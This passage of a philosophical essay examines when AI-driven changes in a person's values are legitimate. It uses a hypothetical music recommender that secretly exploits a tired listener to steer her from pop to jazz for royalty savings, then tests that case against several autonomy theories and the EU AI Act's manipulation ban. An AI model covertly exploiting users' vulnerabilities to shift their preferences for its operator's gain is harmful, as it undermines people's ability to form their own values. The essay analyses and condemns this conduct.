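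Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, argues in a 2023 series of essays on the "value change problem" that whether a change in someone's values is legitimate depends on the process that produced it. An illegitimate change undermines the person's ability to determine her own values. A legitimate change need not be planned, so this account can allow for the listener at the sink. A service would have to leave her able to notice that her tastes are changing and to turn away if she wants to. Ammann's proposal is easier to turn into a design than most of the others. Its weakness is that a person's ability to determine her values also came from upbringing, advertising and friends, so we need a way to tell when an influence undermines that ability and when it helps to form it.

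### From pop to jazz

A hypothetical case shows how far the results of these tests can differ. A listener played mostly pop when she joined a music service and never asked for jazz. The service pays lower royalties on jazz, and its recommender is trained to maximise revenue after royalties. The recommender has detected that she rarely skips tracks late in the evening, when she is tired. It starts putting jazz between her pop songs at that hour and gradually offers less pop, and nobody tells her about the change.

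A year later she plays mostly jazz, goes to concerts and is delighted with her new enthusiasm. The service then offers her as much pop as before, and she still chooses jazz. When a newspaper reveals how the recommender works, she is angry with the company and says she would have skipped those tracks if she had known why they were there, but she doesn't love the music any less.

| Test | Fact that decides it | Verdict |
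|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's endorsement | She is glad to love jazz | The taste is her own |
| Christman in 1991 | She would have resisted if she had known what was happening | The taste is not her own |
| Christman in 2009 | She knows the history and doesn't feel alienated from the taste | The taste is her own |
| Elster's adaptation | She still chooses jazz when pop is back | She learned to like it |
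| Hidden influence | The service secretly exploited her tiredness, if it did so intentionally | Manipulation |
| Indifference to reasons | The service would have used the same method whether or not it showed her what is good about jazz | Manipulation |
| Outcome by her new taste | She enjoys her listening more | Better off |
| Outcome by her old taste | She hears less of what she used to like | Worse off |
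| Callard's aspiration | She wasn't trying to learn to love jazz | Not aspiration |
| Ammann's process | She could have skipped tracks, but didn't know there was anything to turn away from | Doubtful |

Much of this disagreement disappears if we judge her taste and the company's conduct separately. A woman whose friends lied to get her to a party, where she met her husband, can resent the lie and stay happily married. Similarly, the company wronged the listener by exploiting her tiredness, but her love of jazz may now be as much her own as any other taste. Taking the jazz away would be an absurd remedy. The company should instead change how it recommends music and tell her what it did.

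The two versions of Christman's test still conflict over whether the listener's new taste is her own, and her old and new standards still conflict over whether the change was an improvement. The later version of the test seems better here, because the earlier one would also imply that the opera lover's love of opera isn't really his. There is less reason to prefer either of the listener's standards. She liked pop and now likes jazz, and it is hard to see what further fact would make one of these the correct measure of her listening. If there is no such fact, the change may be neither an improvement nor a loss.

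Changing the story a little shows which facts matter. If the service had told her that it was promoting jazz because of the royalties, it would have influenced her openly, though still without regard to her reasons. If she had returned to pop as soon as it became available, Elster would say that she had merely adapted. If the service had led her to online slot machines instead, she might be just as enthusiastic while losing money she needs. That loss would be a strong reason to distrust her approval, and helping her give up the taste would no longer be absurd.

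The tests agree in many other cases. If a student asks for an introduction to jazz, understands how the service chooses her tracks and enjoys the results, her change of taste passes all of them. If a service secretly feeds someone frightening falsehoods until he is miserable and wishes he could stop, the change in what he watches or reads fails nearly all of them. The conflicts between these extremes therefore suggest that legitimacy depends on several facts that usually, but don't always, occur together. They are poor evidence that legitimacy is just a matter of opinion.

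### Where European law draws the line

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI without settling which theory is right. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans, adopted in February 2025, are non-binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the relevant ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone, and the ban can apply even when people know about the technique but can't resist it. For subliminal techniques, the guidelines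 also cover influence on people's values and opinions. Because the law requires both an objectionable method and a bad outcome, the listener who came to love jazz would almost certainly have no case. The guidelines' examples of acceptable influence include a music service that detects users' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too much depressing material.
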